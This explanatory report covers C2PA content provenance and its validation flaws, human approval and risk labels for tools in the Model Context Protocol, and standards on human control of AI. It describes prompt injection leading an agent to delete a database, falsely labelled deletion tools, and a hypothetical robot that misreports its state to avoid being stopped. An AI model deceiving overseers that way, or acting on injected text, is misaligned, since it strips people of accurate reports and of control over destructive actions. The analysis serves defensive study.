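### Watermarks that lead back to a record

C2PA states in its security guidance that it offers no protection against the complete removal of a manifest. Its remedy is a *soft binding*, which can be an invisible watermark or a fingerprint. With a watermark, the generator hides an identifier in the pixels and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If the picture loses its manifest, software can read the identifier and fetch the copy. With a fingerprint, the software calculates a value from the image's own features, without adding anything to the picture, and searches the repository for a close match.

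C2PA has extended this part of the specification. Version 2.0 added a way to record that a tool had applied a watermark, and version 2.2, in May 2025, added a common interface for looking up lost manifests. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) sets out version 2.3, which added procedures for validating soft bindings.

A soft binding gives weaker evidence than a hash. It has to survive cropping and compression, so it can also survive changes that matter. In the bridge example, a recovered manifest could show that the picture came from an AI generator, but the soft binding could not show that the stranger had not changed the pixels. Recovery also depends on someone having stored the manifest, and the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found few repositories in 2025.

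### Why people left the core specification

C2PA's early specifications covered people as well as machines. One C2PA text listed authorship as a possible subject of assertions and let signers add the credentials of the individuals involved. Version 2.0 removed these provisions in January 2024, which C2PA called a "philosophical change". C2PA has since focused on identifying the camera, application or service that signed the claim, which its *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* calls "machine" identity.

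Privacy was one reason for the change. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video as evidence, joined C2PA at the start and helped write its guiding principles. In one scenario in WITNESS's *Harms modelling in the C2PA*, an activist accidentally includes a location in a file and becomes a target. In another, a government abuses the system to make journalists identify themselves. *Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes how WITNESS also led C2PA's assessment of 38 potential harms, with consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok.

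The World Privacy Forum attributes the removal partly to C2PA's aim of protecting people at risk, and partly to a wish to separate how a file was made from who made it. The change also suited manufacturers, who could now vouch for their products without having to identify their customers. But there is no sign that manufacturers forced it through, and a human rights group had argued for privacy from inside the coalition, so the removal is poor evidence that manufacturers captured the standard.

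The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), a separate body formed a month later, took over statements about people. Its *Identity Assertion* lets a person or organisation add a second signature with their own credential. Trust over IP's *C2PA and identity overview* (2024) describes this as a trust signal independent of the signature from the camera or application. C2PA recommends the assertion to news organisations and concedes that the identity behind news content is "often critically important to consumers", but recording that identity is now an optional extension.

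Anonymous sources still face some risk of being identified. C2PA only "strongly encourages" companies to let creators control what goes into a manifest, and Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory note that the more detailed privacy guidance is voluntary. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, retells a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and enters her name, email address and country during installation. She later sends footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but the software's default settings expose her identity.

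C2PA has meanwhile sought to make the specification a formal ISO standard. Version 2.1, released in September 2024, included many editorial changes to prepare the text for ISO. By 2025, the draft standard on Content Credentials, ISO 22144, had reached the committee stage, one stage before the enquiry vote.

### Testing the narrow claim

A validator should at least detect tampering reliably. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether C2PA validators do. Most of the team came from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one member worked at the NSA. They found that C2PA makes only two security claims: that a conforming validator can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to the file outside "exclusion ranges", which the hash does not cover. They concluded that C2PA's specifications and products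 achieve neither.

In the clearest example, photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III sign an AI image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another conforming validator reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

C2PA made revocation checks optional out of concern for privacy. The only check it allows is to ask an online service about a particular certificate, which can reveal what someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues answer that validators could protect privacy better by downloading a list of all revoked certificates, but C2PA forbids this.

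Exclusion ranges also exist for privacy reasons, letting people remove sensitive data such as a location after the camera has signed the file. The researchers used one to replace the GPS location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. They could also replace the timestamp on a signed file without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it.

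Some records expired. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. In C2PA's own camera example, by contrast, the manifest "would remain valid indefinitely".

C2PA certifies products through a conformance programme, but Golaszewski and colleagues found that the programme relies largely on companies' own reports and does not examine how a product works. WITNESS has argued for an independent body that could recommend revoking the certificates of harmful products. Most of the security flaws look repairable, and C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

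### What platforms show

Most people will see a credential only if a social media platform displays it. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video to eight major platforms. According to a copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-generated, and it did so in the video's description, where few viewers would look. The system can therefore fail on almost every platform, though a test with one video is too small to establish how often it does.

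Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran a larger test. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

A later audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The same five platforms took part:

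| Platform | Share of AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

These tests measured labels, which are only indirect evidence of what happened to the manifests. A missing label could mean that the generator attached no record, that the platform discarded the record unread, or that the platform read it and displayed nothing. Membership of C2PA has not guaranteed a label on Google's YouTube or Meta's Instagram.

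A platform also would not necessarily break the standard by discarding a manifest. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) sets separate requirements for the file format, for tools that create credentials and for tools that verify them. A platform that neither creates nor verifies credentials falls outside all three, so C2PA has left the last step to companies that its requirements do not bind.

YouTube has since begun to label videos with significant AI content automatically. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* reports that creators can usually dispute a label, but not if C2PA metadata confirms that AI generated the whole video. YouTube thus treats the record as conclusive in that case, which makes the flaws in validation more serious. If someone attached a false record of AI generation to genuine footage, its owner might be unable to appeal.

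### Europe's marking rules

The EU's AI Act requires marks on AI-generated content, whereas a signing camera marks genuine photographs. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form so that software can detect it as artificial, as far as this is technically feasible. Organisations that use these systems must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026.

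The Act does not require C2PA. Its recitals list cryptographic proof of provenance as one possible technique, alongside watermarks, fingerprints and logs. The practical detail is in a code of practice written by independent experts. The European Commission published the final version on 10 June 2026, as announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code is voluntary, and following it creates no presumption of conformity because it is not a harmonised standard. In *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), Jones Day still expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance.

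Drafts of the code combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark, since either can fail alone. A C2PA manifest can serve as the signed metadata, but it would be unlikely to satisfy Article 50 by itself, because a screenshot removes it and leaves nothing for software to detect.

The duties fall on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. A platform that only hosts someone else's picture has no duty under Article 50 to preserve the picture's manifest. But another EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists the marking of deepfakes among the measures the largest platforms may have to take. Masnick objects that the rules require too much marking. After Anthropic began watermarking text because of them, he argued that a label meaning only "some AI was used" does not distinguish a non-native speaker who wants help with English from a fraudster.

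### An honest claim and a misleading badge

C2PA's guide for the public states that provenance alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Under the principle adopted in the specification, C2PA should judge only whether the assertions are well formed, belong to the file and are free from tampering, not whether the provenance data is good or bad.

There are good reasons for this restraint. Software can check a signature but not whether a bridge collapsed, and few people would want a coalition of technology companies to decide that. Outsiders can also test a precise claim, as Golaszewski and colleagues did. A signature ties a false statement to a particular key, whereas P3P's false tokens carried no proof of who wrote them.

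The narrow claim is most useful to people who need to show that their media is genuine. A broadcaster, for example, can show that a clip in circulation matches the one it released. Kodera (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, uses the example of wartime Ukraine to describe how C2PA's role is shifting from exposing fakes towards proving that real footage is real.

Critics worry about how the public will interpret this claim when it appears as a badge. C2PA defines "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. By that definition, a signed photograph of a staged scene is authentic. The public guide describes an icon indicating that a file and its provenance are "authentic and intact", which most people would probably take to mean the picture is real. In Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, Britain's government presented its October 2026 trial as a way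 to help people spot "trusted" content. Golaszewski and colleagues found that promotional material had sometimes overstated what the technology delivers. These examples are evidence of how organisations describe credentials rather than how viewers understand them, but such descriptions make the misreading easy.

People may also distrust anything without a credential. C2PA's guide says "Maybe" when it addresses whether they should, then explains that nobody should judge a file purely on the absence of a credential. The World Privacy Forum cites an electoral researcher who tried the system on an observation mission and expected warnings of "unknown" origin to confuse people and make them distrustful. It also found a camera maker that planned to offer the feature only to selected media outlets, under a separate licence. An amateur who films police violence on an old phone would have no credential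 to show.

C2PA is defining security levels for signing certificates, because a key inside a well-protected camera deserves more trust than one in an ordinary application. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) warned in February that there was still no guidance on how those levels should affect what viewers see.

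## The Model Context Protocol: human approval and risk labels for AI agents' tools

An AI agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by searching a mailbox, changing a database or deleting files. Developers call each of these abilities a *tool*. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared way of connecting tools to models, so a company can write one connector for its service that any compatible AI application can use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

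Because agents make mistakes and outsiders can mislead them, the first version of MCP included the idea that a person should agree before an agent uses a tool. That idea is still in the text two years later, but only as a recommendation. Over the same period, the project's maintainers turned the rules on access to servers into long, detailed requirements. The protocol's history only partly supports the obvious explanation, which is that software can check an access right but cannot check whether a person has thought about what they are approving.

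### One tool call from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) divides the work among three pieces of software. The *host* is the AI application a person uses, such as a chat program or code editor. A *server* offers tools, and may run on the same computer as the host or be reached over the internet. A *client* is the part of the host that handles the connection to a server.

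Suppose a user asks an assistant to clear out some old drafts, and the host is connected to a file server:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description, the arguments it needs and, optionally, some labels about its risks.
2. The host gives these descriptions to the model along with the user's request.
3. The model picks `delete_file` and fills in the path of a draft.
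4. The host may show the user the proposed call and wait for an answer.
5. The client sends the call to the server.
6. The server deletes the file and returns a result. The client passes this to the model, which picks another tool or replies to the user.

Without its routine fields, the message in step 5 looks like this:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "delete_file",
            "arguments": {"path": "drafts/march.txt"}}}
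```

The client sends the server the same message whether or not the host paused at step 4, so the message doesn't indicate whether anyone approved the deletion.

### The same SHOULD in 2024 and 2026

The tools page in the protocol's first version, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), recommends that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, indicate when it uses one and ask for confirmation. A company that runs its agent unattended overnight could easily claim a valid reason for having no human in the loop. The maintainers kept the human-in-the-loop sentence word for word in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), from the version of 28 July 2026.

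The overview that accompanies each version uses stricter wording. In 2024 it stated that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the overview gives such words their defined force only in capitals. A conscientious developer could still read it as an obligation in ordinary English, although the requirement used to check conformance is only a SHOULD.

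The texts also differ on which calls need a person's consent. The overview includes calls to every tool, while the security advice at the end of the tools page mentions only "sensitive operations". A host that asks before deleting files but not before reading them would follow the security advice but not the overview.

| Version | Approval of tool calls | Risk labels | Approval of requests to use the host's model |
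|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | SHOULD on the tools page, "must" in the overview | None | "must" in the overview |
| 2025-11-25 | Same | Untrusted unless the server is trusted | SHOULD on the feature's own page, "must" in the overview |
| 2026-07-28 | Same SHOULD on the tools page | Clients MUST treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Feature deprecated |

The maintainers concede in every overview that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". They ask implementers to build consent into their applications instead, again with a SHOULD. Asking for approval has therefore become optional, and responsibility for it has shifted to the host's maker. It is sensible to give the host's maker this responsibility, because only the host has a screen in front of the user. However, customers cannot tell from a product's support for MCP whether it will ask before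 it acts.

Under the protocol's list of security advice, servers MUST validate their inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise what they return. The list contains only recommendations for clients, including one to show users what a tool is about to receive so that private data doesn't leak.

### Approval of a feature that is on its way out

MCP's most detailed language on approval concerned *sampling*, which lets a server send requests to the user's model, for example to summarise a long report the server has fetched. The 2024 overview stated that users must explicitly approve any such request, and that they should control whether sampling happened, what prompt the model received and which results the server could see. On the feature's own page, Model Context Protocol (2025) used the weaker term SHOULD for the approval requirement.

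In 2026 the maintainers deprecated sampling, meaning it still works but new software should not adopt it. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* gives their reasons. Few clients had ever supported sampling, and servers could call a model provider directly. Sampling was also hard to implement correctly, and the maintainers listed human approval first among the difficulties. They argued that removing sampling would also improve security, because a hostile server could use it to mislead the model or extract data.

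The release-candidate overview of the Model Context Protocol no longer contains the principle about approving sampling, but it keeps the line about consent for tools. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) allows sampling itself to be removed in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. On the project's current timetable, that version is due in September 2027.

Few clients offered this feature, so few people can have lost a protection they were using. Under the replacement, a server calls a model through its own account and need not show anyone the prompt it sends. Servers could always do this, so the change removes a more transparent option without adding a new one. The proposal is more interesting as evidence about approval in general, because the maintainers openly listed the work of asking a person among their reasons for dropping the feature.

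### Four hints and their defaults

The version of March 2025 introduced *tool annotations*, which are labels that a server attaches to its own tools. A year later Ola Hungerford, an MCP maintainer, Sam Morrow of GitHub and Luca Chang of Amazon Web Services (AWS) reviewed them in a post on the Model Context Protocol blog. Four of the labels describe risk:

| Label | What "true" means | Value if the label is missing | What a client might do |
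|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation if true |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes can destroy things, not only add them | true | Warn the user if true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | false | Retry after a failure if true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with people or systems outside a closed domain | true | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

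MCP's defaults are cautious when a server supplies no labels. The client should assume that the tool may destroy something, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world. Under P3P, by contrast, a missing token counted in the website's favour. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang report that, in practice, many servers ship without labels and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

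The word "hint" came out of an argument during the review of the original proposal. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, thought the labels would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what clients could do with labels they couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted clients to ignore labels from untrusted servers altogether. The compromise was to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust hints by default. A client with reason to trust a particular server may rely on its hints more.

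### A deletion tool labelled as read-only

Suppose a developer builds the file server from the earlier example. The developer writes the labels for `list_files`, copies them to `delete_file` and forgets to change them:

```json
{"name": "delete_file",
 "description": "Removes one file from a folder",
 "annotations": {"readOnlyHint": true}}
```

The user asks the assistant to tidy a folder, and the model wrongly decides that a signed contract is an old draft.

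| | Client that trusts the label | Client that does not |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes about `delete_file` | It only reads | It may destroy something |
| What it does before the call | Sends it at once | Shows the tool and the path, and waits |
| What happens to the contract | The server deletes it | The user can refuse |
| What it does with `list_files`, whose label is true | Sends the call at once | Asks the user again |

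The last row shows the drawback of distrust. A cautious client also interrupts the user about harmless tools, and a user who has approved thirty file listings may approve a deletion without reading it.

Both clients can conform to the standard. The first only has to regard the server as trusted, which the specification lets the client decide. According to the March post, most clients trust any server the user has installed. Such a client can believe every label it receives and still obey the MUST about untrusted labels. It can also skip the confirmation without breaking an absolute rule, because approval is only a SHOULD.

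A malicious developer could write the same false label on purpose, and the client could not detect it. Hungerford, Morrow and Chang acknowledge this and advise developers to use labels to improve the user's experience, but to base safety guarantees on controls that don't depend on trusting the server, such as limits on network access. Another such control is *sandboxing*, which confines a program to a small part of the machine. A sandbox that confined the server to one folder would have protected the rest of the disk, but the contract in that folder would still be gone.

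### Five proposals for richer labels

A label on one tool also reveals little about what happens when an agent combines several. The developer Simon Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of three capabilities in one agent: reading private data, taking in text from strangers and sending information out. A stranger's text may then trick the model into sending out the private data. Each tool may be harmless alone, and users routinely combine tools from several servers. None of the four hints identifies a tool that reads private data.

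By March 2026 there were five open proposals for new labels or closely related features. Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote the one on trust and sensitivity (number 1913) after finding gaps while their companies used MCP in their products. It would label the results that tools return as well as the tools themselves. According to a commit message reproduced in Model Context Protocol's *Tool Resolution*, a mark for sensitive data would persist through the agent's session. A client could then let an agent read a salary file but stop it from emailing anyone afterwards. A contributor with the username sambhav proposed a broader set for governance and user interfaces (1984). The other three would each add a single label: `trustedHint` (1487), `secretHint` (1560) and `unsafeOutputHint` (1561).

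The maintainers suggested questions to ask about any new label, including whether a client would do anything differently because of it and whether it is a hint or a contract. They argue that if a label is useful only when it is true, the guarantee belongs in the authorisation layer or in the software that runs the tool. This is sound engineering, but it sets a hard test for safety labels, because the ones people most want to rely on are useful only when they are true.

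An interest group took up the proposals in April. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, it can make recommendations but cannot change the specification. The charter lists proposals 1913 and 1984 as drafts. In late November 2026, the protocol's index of proposals listed none of the five as accepted or final, though it included dozens of finished proposals on other subjects.

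The maintainers published a new roadmap in August 2026 that gives faster review to proposals in five priority areas. These include agent identity and the format of tool results, but not risk labels. Demand for the labels is mixed. The March post describes developers of autonomous agents who see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, and business customers who want many more labels than exist.

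### Authorisation became required text

*Authorisation* determines which programs may use a server and what they may do with it. MCP bases it on OAuth, a framework that many websites use. A person logs in to a service and agrees to give an application access. The application then receives a *token*, a string of characters that it sends with later requests. The service can limit what the token allows and reject it once it has expired.

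Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires implementers to follow the security practices of OAuth 2.1. A client MUST name the server for which it wants a token, and under Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations*, a server MUST check that each token it receives was issued for that server. A dishonest server that receives a user's token therefore can't use it at another server that makes this check.

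Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes stricter rules in the July 2026 version. A client may deal with many servers and several login services, and an attacker can try to make it confuse them. When a login service identifies itself in its response, the client MUST now compare that identity with the one it expected. The client MUST also store its credentials separately for each login service, and MUST NOT use one service's credentials with another.

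Authorisation as a whole is optional in MCP, as IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy, points out. Many servers run on the user's own machine, where a login would make little sense. But developers who choose to support authorisation have precise requirements to follow, while those who choose to support human approval get a few lines of advice.

Authorisation cannot replace human approval, because a token that lets an assistant manage a folder lets it delete the contract as well as the drafts. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of security and safety in MCP, describes a scenario in which an attacker plants a document in a company's knowledge base and the model then mistakenly treats deleting a database as permitted. The survey classes this as a security breach that triggers a safety failure. If the agent already holds a valid token for that database, an access check will let the request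 through.

### Whether a standard can require what no one can check

This difference between authorisation and approval seems to reflect what a server can check. A server can inspect a token and refuse a bad one, so a program that ignores the authorisation rules soon stops working. But a missing confirmation causes no error, and the maintainers say that the protocol cannot enforce consent.

But MCP does contain absolute requirements that nobody can check from its messages. For example, a client MUST distrust the labels of an untrusted server, but no message shows whether it does. The strongest counterexample to the obvious explanation, that a protocol can't have such requirements, concerns installation. Some applications let a user install a local server with one click, which runs a command on the user's machine. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky,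 2025) proposed that such an application MUST first show the full command and a warning, and MUST NOT go ahead unless the user actively agrees. The maintainers gave the proposal final status, even though Delimarsky says it changes nothing in the messages between client and server.

The maintainers also strengthened a rule about the questions that servers can put to a user through the client. Each question must now be linked to something the client asked for, but until 2026 this link was only a SHOULD. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) made it a MUST, partly so that users would understand why a question had appeared and partly because the stricter rule made connections simpler to build. A GitHub search had also found only one program that would break, and it belonged to the proposal's author. The maintainers considered a softer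 SHOULD NOT but rejected it because the ambiguity would prevent the simplification.

The burden a rule places on developers and users seems to explain these cases better than how easily compliance can be checked. Two popular code editors, Visual Studio Code and Cursor, already asked for consent before installing a server, and users see that dialog only once per server. The rule about unexpected questions affected almost no one and saved engineers work. If the standard said that users MUST approve every tool call, every fully autonomous agent would violate it, including products sold by the companies behind MCP. Users might also see so many prompts that they stopped reading them. A narrower rule, such as mandatory confirmation for tools that may destroy data, would avoid much of this trouble, but it would still depend on labels supplied by the servers themselves, or else on the cautious defaults.

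Whether a requirement can be tested may matter more from now on. Since 2026, a proposal to change the standard can't become final until the project's test suite contains a matching scenario, according to Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 Release Candidate* (2026). This is a good rule for interoperability, but the project uses the suite to grade software libraries, and the application built on a library controls whether a prompt appears. The official Ruby library passed all 67 server scenarios and all 50 client scenarios in 2026, yet an application that uses it could still delete files without asking. A proposal like Delimarsky's, which came with no reference implementation, would probably be harder to finalize under the new rule.

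### Who maintains the protocol

Anthropic ran MCP for its first year, then transferred it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. MCP Playground Online's *MCP 2026 Roadmap* gives the transfer date as 9 December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation received an agent from the payments company Block and a file format from OpenAI at the same time. OrchestKit's *MCP Patterns* lists its top-tier members as AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

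Anyone may propose a change in public, and working groups help shape it, but a small group of core maintainers decides what goes into a release. The process does not include an enquiry among national bodies, as ISO's does, or a vote of the members. Among the core maintainers, David Soria Parra, a co-inventor of MCP, and Den Delimarsky work for Anthropic, and Nick Cooper works for OpenAI. The charter of the group on tool annotations listed eight members: three from GitHub, which Microsoft owns, two from Microsoft itself, and one each from OpenAI, Cloudflare and the retailer Nordstrom. None represented a consumer organisation or a trade union.

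The March post presents this membership as an advantage, because companies that build both hosts and servers need expressive labels that other clients will honour. These companies do know the problem from both sides, but they also sell agents, and buyers prefer agents that interrupt them less.

That gives them a motive to keep approval weak, but the record doesn't show the change in the text that Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires. Both the SHOULD on the tools page and the gap between it and "must" date from the first version Anthropic published. No known draft contained a binding rule on tool approval that a vendor then removed.

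### What the maintainers were willing to break

The July 2026 version broke backward compatibility on purpose, so compatibility explains less here than it often does when a committee leaves a weak rule alone. Under the old design, a client and a server began with a handshake and could then keep a *session*, a shared memory of the connection. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that this worked well for one application talking to one program on the same computer. But a large company runs many copies of a server and spreads requests among them, and a client with a session had to keep returning to the copy that stored it. The maintainers removed the handshake and the session, and each request now carries everything a server needs to answer it. Developers who had relied on sessions had to rewrite their software.

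The safety changes were less disruptive. When the maintainers tightened the check on login services, they required clients to verify a service's identity if it was sent, but only recommended that services send it. They announced that a later version would reject responses without it, giving operators time to adapt. The rule about unexpected questions broke only one known program. The list of changes contains nothing about risk labels or the approval of tool calls. Developers had pressed for an easier way to run servers at scale, but no comparable group was asking for mandatory confirmations.

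The redesign did help one form of approval. A server can now stop partway through a call and return a request for more input, such as "Delete 3 files?", and the client resends the call with the user's answer. The head of product at Supabase, a database company, said that its servers could not easily make such requests before because they kept no sessions, but that they could now request the user's confirmation before running a query that deletes data.

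This adds a sort of approval that does appear in the messages, because the server can refuse to continue until it receives an acceptance. The server still can't detect whether a person clicked the button or the host filled in the answer. The roadmap mentions "human-presence attestation", a way to distinguish an application that a person is using from an agent running alone, but only as a topic under discussion (Model Context Protocol). The server's developer also decides whether to ask for approval, and a developer careless enough to label a deletion tool as read-only is unlikely to have added a question.

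If a call is sent twice, the server may carry out part of the action twice. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* cites May 2026 guidance in which the NSA warned that MCP does not directly enforce protection against this. `idempotentHint` addresses this problem, but only as a hint.

Akamai accepts that the new version removes several old dangers, including hijacked sessions and unsolicited prompts, but objects that responsibility for critical security boundaries now falls entirely on developers. Akamai has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells security services to developers. SecurityWeek says that the protocol itself has not become more vulnerable, but that developers have more to defend in the servers they build on it. That distinction favours the maintainers, but it makes little difference to a user who has lost files.

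The maintainers' best argument against a binding rule is that customers might trust agents more than they should if the standard required approval and hosts implemented it as a button that people press by reflex. A sandbox protects people even when they aren't paying attention. This is a strong argument against relying on approval alone, but a weaker defence of the current text, because the maintainers could have required either confirmation or an equivalent technical limit for destructive tools, and they have required neither.

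### Agents whose users are absent

All of this assumes that a person is available to ask. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Roadmap* says that authorisation currently depends on a person approving access in a browser, but that more and more callers are agents acting for a user who isn't present. The maintainers want servers to be able to recognise these agents and identify whose authority they are acting under.

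NIST has also started with security and identity. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing AI agents. In February it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. That month NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying and authorising agents, which named MCP and OAuth among the standards it might build on. In the paper, the centre asked how to link an agent's identity to a human's so that a person can authorise what the agent does. An answer would help servers verify who gave permission, but not whether that person understood the action.

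In November 2026, the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog about a draft extension for transferring files, which suggests how approval might work in future. A host must get the user's approval before sending a file, or follow "agent policy" if no user is present. The user approves the transfer before the host knows where the file will go, so a malicious server could still direct it to a destination of its own. The draft recommends that hosts send files only to addresses on a permitted list, and the maintainers have asked developers whether to make this mandatory.

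## Human control of AI systems in ISO and European standards

The Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that users approve tool calls, and this approval gives them control over only one action at a time. AI safety researchers usually use "control" more broadly, to mean that a person should be able to stop or correct the whole system and that the system should have no incentive to prevent this. ISO, IEC and the European standards bodies have addressed the person's ability to intervene in some detail, but none of the text they have made public addresses the system's incentives.

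### Control in AI safety research

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators step in to correct it, despite the default incentives of rational agents to resist. Even an agent without malice has these incentives, because it is less likely to achieve almost any goal once somebody has switched it off or changed the goal. The researchers imagined a shutdown button. The agent should shut down safely when someone presses it, without trying to prevent or cause the press, and any new subsystems the agent builds should obey the button too. MIRI, the research institute where three of the four researchers worked, said in its announcement *New paper* (2014) that no proposal had yet met all of these criteria.

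Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to leave its own off switch alone. In their model the robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks its action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human, and that switching off is worth 0. With these invented numbers, the average results are:

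- acting at once: ½ × 10 + ½ × (−6) = 2
- waiting for a human who never makes a mistake: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- waiting for a human who decides wrongly 40% of the time: ½ × (0.6 × 10) + ½ × (0.4 × −6) = 1.8

A robot that wants the best result for a human will wait for that person's decision if the person reliably allows good actions and stops bad ones. If the person is unreliable, the robot does slightly better by bypassing them. If the robot already knows what the action is worth, it gains nothing by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this model to any beliefs the robot may hold and any pattern of human error. In both versions, the robot's incentive to accept control depends on its own uncertainty and the human's judgement, so an inspector could not discover this incentive by testing the off switch.

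### Controllability in ISO/IEC 22989 and TS 8200

SC 42 is the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. Its vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC 22989 (ISO/IEC, 2022), defines *controllability* as the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in the system's functioning. It also defines an AI agent as an automated entity that acts to achieve its goals, and an autonomous system as one that can change its goal or intended use without outside control. The committee therefore had terms for systems whose goals might conflict with an operator's.

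It took a different starting point in technical specification TS 8200, ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), which adopts the vocabulary's definition of controllability. There, an AI system "does not control itself" but is under the control of an external agent. The specification breaks this control down into states of the system and transfers of control between agents. In the case of a hospital delivery robot, it might work like this:

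1. The robot reports its state to a controller, for example "driving" or "waiting for a lift".
2. The controller takes over some of the robot's *control points*, the parts of its interface that accept commands, such as the brake.
3. The controller sends an instruction, and the robot moves into a *safe state*, such as standing still beside a wall.
4. The controller releases the control points, and the robot carries on.

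To be controllable, a system must be able to show its states to a controller, and it must accept and execute instructions that change those states. ISO/IEC classes any uncertain state as unsafe. It also recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it, and that qualified people be able to observe it, for instance through logs. Designers can also weigh the drawbacks of control, including side effects such as a parked robot blocking a corridor.

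The specification's later clauses cover requirements, levels of controllability and tests, and two annexes give examples of test documentation. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the full text. The free preview ends on the second page of clause 5, so non-paying readers can see that clause 9 covers functional and non-functional testing, but they can't see what a system has to do to pass.

The public definitions leave a gap, because a system that misreports its state may not count as out of control. ISO/IEC calls a system *out of control* if it "cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions". It gives interrupted communication, limited resources, security and "system defection" (probably meaning a defect) as examples of causes. Suppose the delivery robot's software has learned that it makes fewer deliveries when it is stopped, and it reports "waiting for a lift" whenever a true report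 might lead the controller to stop it. The robot can still receive and execute every instruction, so it is not out of control under this definition. It fails the condition about showing its state, but only someone with another source of information would discover this.

ISO/IEC deliberately leaves open who or what controls an AI system, so the controller need not be human. It suggests that an external agent could use reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by reward, to work out its control decisions. This would allow one AI system to supervise another, which some researchers hope will help people oversee systems more capable than themselves. But the definition of a controller requires only that it be authorised, not that it understand the system or, if it is an AI, that it be trustworthy.

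### Article 14 and the European draft

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, which covers *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to do five things, which *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to a coding agent, lists:

- understand what the system can and can't do
- remain aware of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
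- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that the stop button or similar mechanism should halt the system in a safe state. According to the handbook, however, no control on the user's own machine can undo a message that an AI agent has already sent, so a person has to approve such actions in advance.

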